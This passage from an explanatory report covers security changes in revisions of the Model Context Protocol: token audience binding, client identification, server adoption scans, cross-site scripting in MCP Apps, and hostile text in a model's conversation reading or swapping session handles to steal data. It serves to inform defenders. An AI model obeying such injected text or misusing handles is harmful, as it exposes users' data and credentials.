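| November 2025 | A new way for clients to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | The older way is on its way out, and clients check who answered a login request |

OAuth is the system behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". A user logs in with a service they trust, and that service gives the client a token, a piece of text that grants limited access. The client shows the token to the server and never handles the user's password.

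The June 2025 change closes a gap in this arrangement. Suppose an assistant uses a calendar server and a malicious weather server. If tokens don't specify which server they are for, the weather server may be able to obtain one that also works on the calendar server. Under the revised rules, the client names the server when it requests a token, and the calendar server should reject tokens meant for other servers.

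The later changes concern clients and login services. Instead of registering itself automatically with each login service it meets, a client using the newer method gives a web address where its maker publishes its details, so the service can see which site is behind it. The July 2026 revision also requires clients to check which login service sent a reply. Without that check, an attacker who runs one service might trick a client into handing over a login code that came from another.

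These changes are structural in one sense, because a programmer who uses an up-to-date kit no longer has to design a login system. But a server's author can still leave the login out. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), which summarizes a report by the internet company Akamai, says that the July revision "mandates OAuth 2.1". Kale's *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026), written after the revision came out, says that the protocol requires no authentication by default. Both can be true if the revision requires OAuth 2.1 only for servers that have logins.

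The rules also don't apply to the launch dispute, because they cover servers that clients reach over a network. A STDIO server already runs on the user's machine with the user's permissions.

### How many servers followed

Nobody appears to have published how many deployed MCP servers follow each revision. Dhamsania writes in a headline that older servers "may not have kept up", but gives no number in the article.

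All four main official kits supported the July 2026 revision by the end of its first day, according to Kale. Cloudflare's kit for building agents did too, and customers such as Sentry and Linear adopted the revision right away. Those companies are large or well staffed, though, and a kit that supports the new rules has no effect on a server its author has abandoned.

Scans of live servers give a rough idea of how far the login rules had spread. Censys found 12,520 MCP services open to the internet in late April 2026, though some of them may have required a login. Padilla's scan that July is more informative. Most of the servers it found lacked the protocol's login system, 16 months after MCP added one. The scan could not reach servers on private networks, where companies may be more or less careful.

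A proper count would not be hard to make. Under the older revisions, a client and a server agreed on a protocol version when they connected, and under the newest, each request includes its version. A scanner could therefore ask every public server which versions it accepts, try to list its tools without logging in, and repeat both tests every few months. The obstacle would be the optional login if servers moved to new revisions but still listed their tools without one, or authors who don't update if servers stayed on old revisions.

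### Old flaws in the new revision

The July 2026 revision also shows that improving a standard can introduce an old class of flaw. The revision added MCP Apps, which let a server send an interactive page for the AI application to display. An attacker could store a script through one of the server's tools, and the script would run when another user opened the page. This is cross-site scripting, which CERT described 26 years earlier.

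The designers partly anticipated this. The application displays the page in a sandbox, a restricted part of the browser that limits what a script can reach. Kale accepts that the sandbox should prevent a complete takeover, but a script could still show the user a false message or a convincing request for a password. Whether these flaws become common will depend largely on whether the kits escape text in such pages by default, as web frameworks eventually did.

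Another change removed sessions, in which a server remembers a client from one request to the next. A server now gives the client a handle, a piece of text that refers to earlier work, and the client sends it back when it needs that work. The handle passes through the model's conversation, so an attacker who gets hostile text into that conversation may be able to read the handle or substitute another. A server that treats the handle as proof of identity would then give the attacker someone else's data. To prevent this, the server has to check on every request that the handle belongs to the person using it.

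That check is again the developer's job. According to SC Media's summary of its report, Akamai found that the revision removes some risks from the protocol but puts more responsibility on developers and the companies that run the servers. Akamai sells products that protect servers, so it has a reason to emphasise what is left to do. Even so, the individuals who build most MCP servers are poorly placed to take on more of this work.

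### The time a full repair takes

Makers may also choose small repairs because they are short of time. One product can attract many reports, as the 29 Langflow records from a single day suggest. Somebody has to read each report to find out whether it matters, and some do not, like most of the flaws that a model flagged for Oliveira and Fiser.

IBM can pay people to do that. A volunteer who maintains a small library in the evenings can't do it for dozens of reports at once, and will naturally patch the reported line and move on. Redesigning the code so that the same kind of flaw can't recur takes longer, and is hardest to fit in when many reports are waiting. AI may help, since models can write patches as well as find flaws. But a maintainer can check a one-line patch more easily than a new design, so faster patching could still leave the vulnerability class in place.
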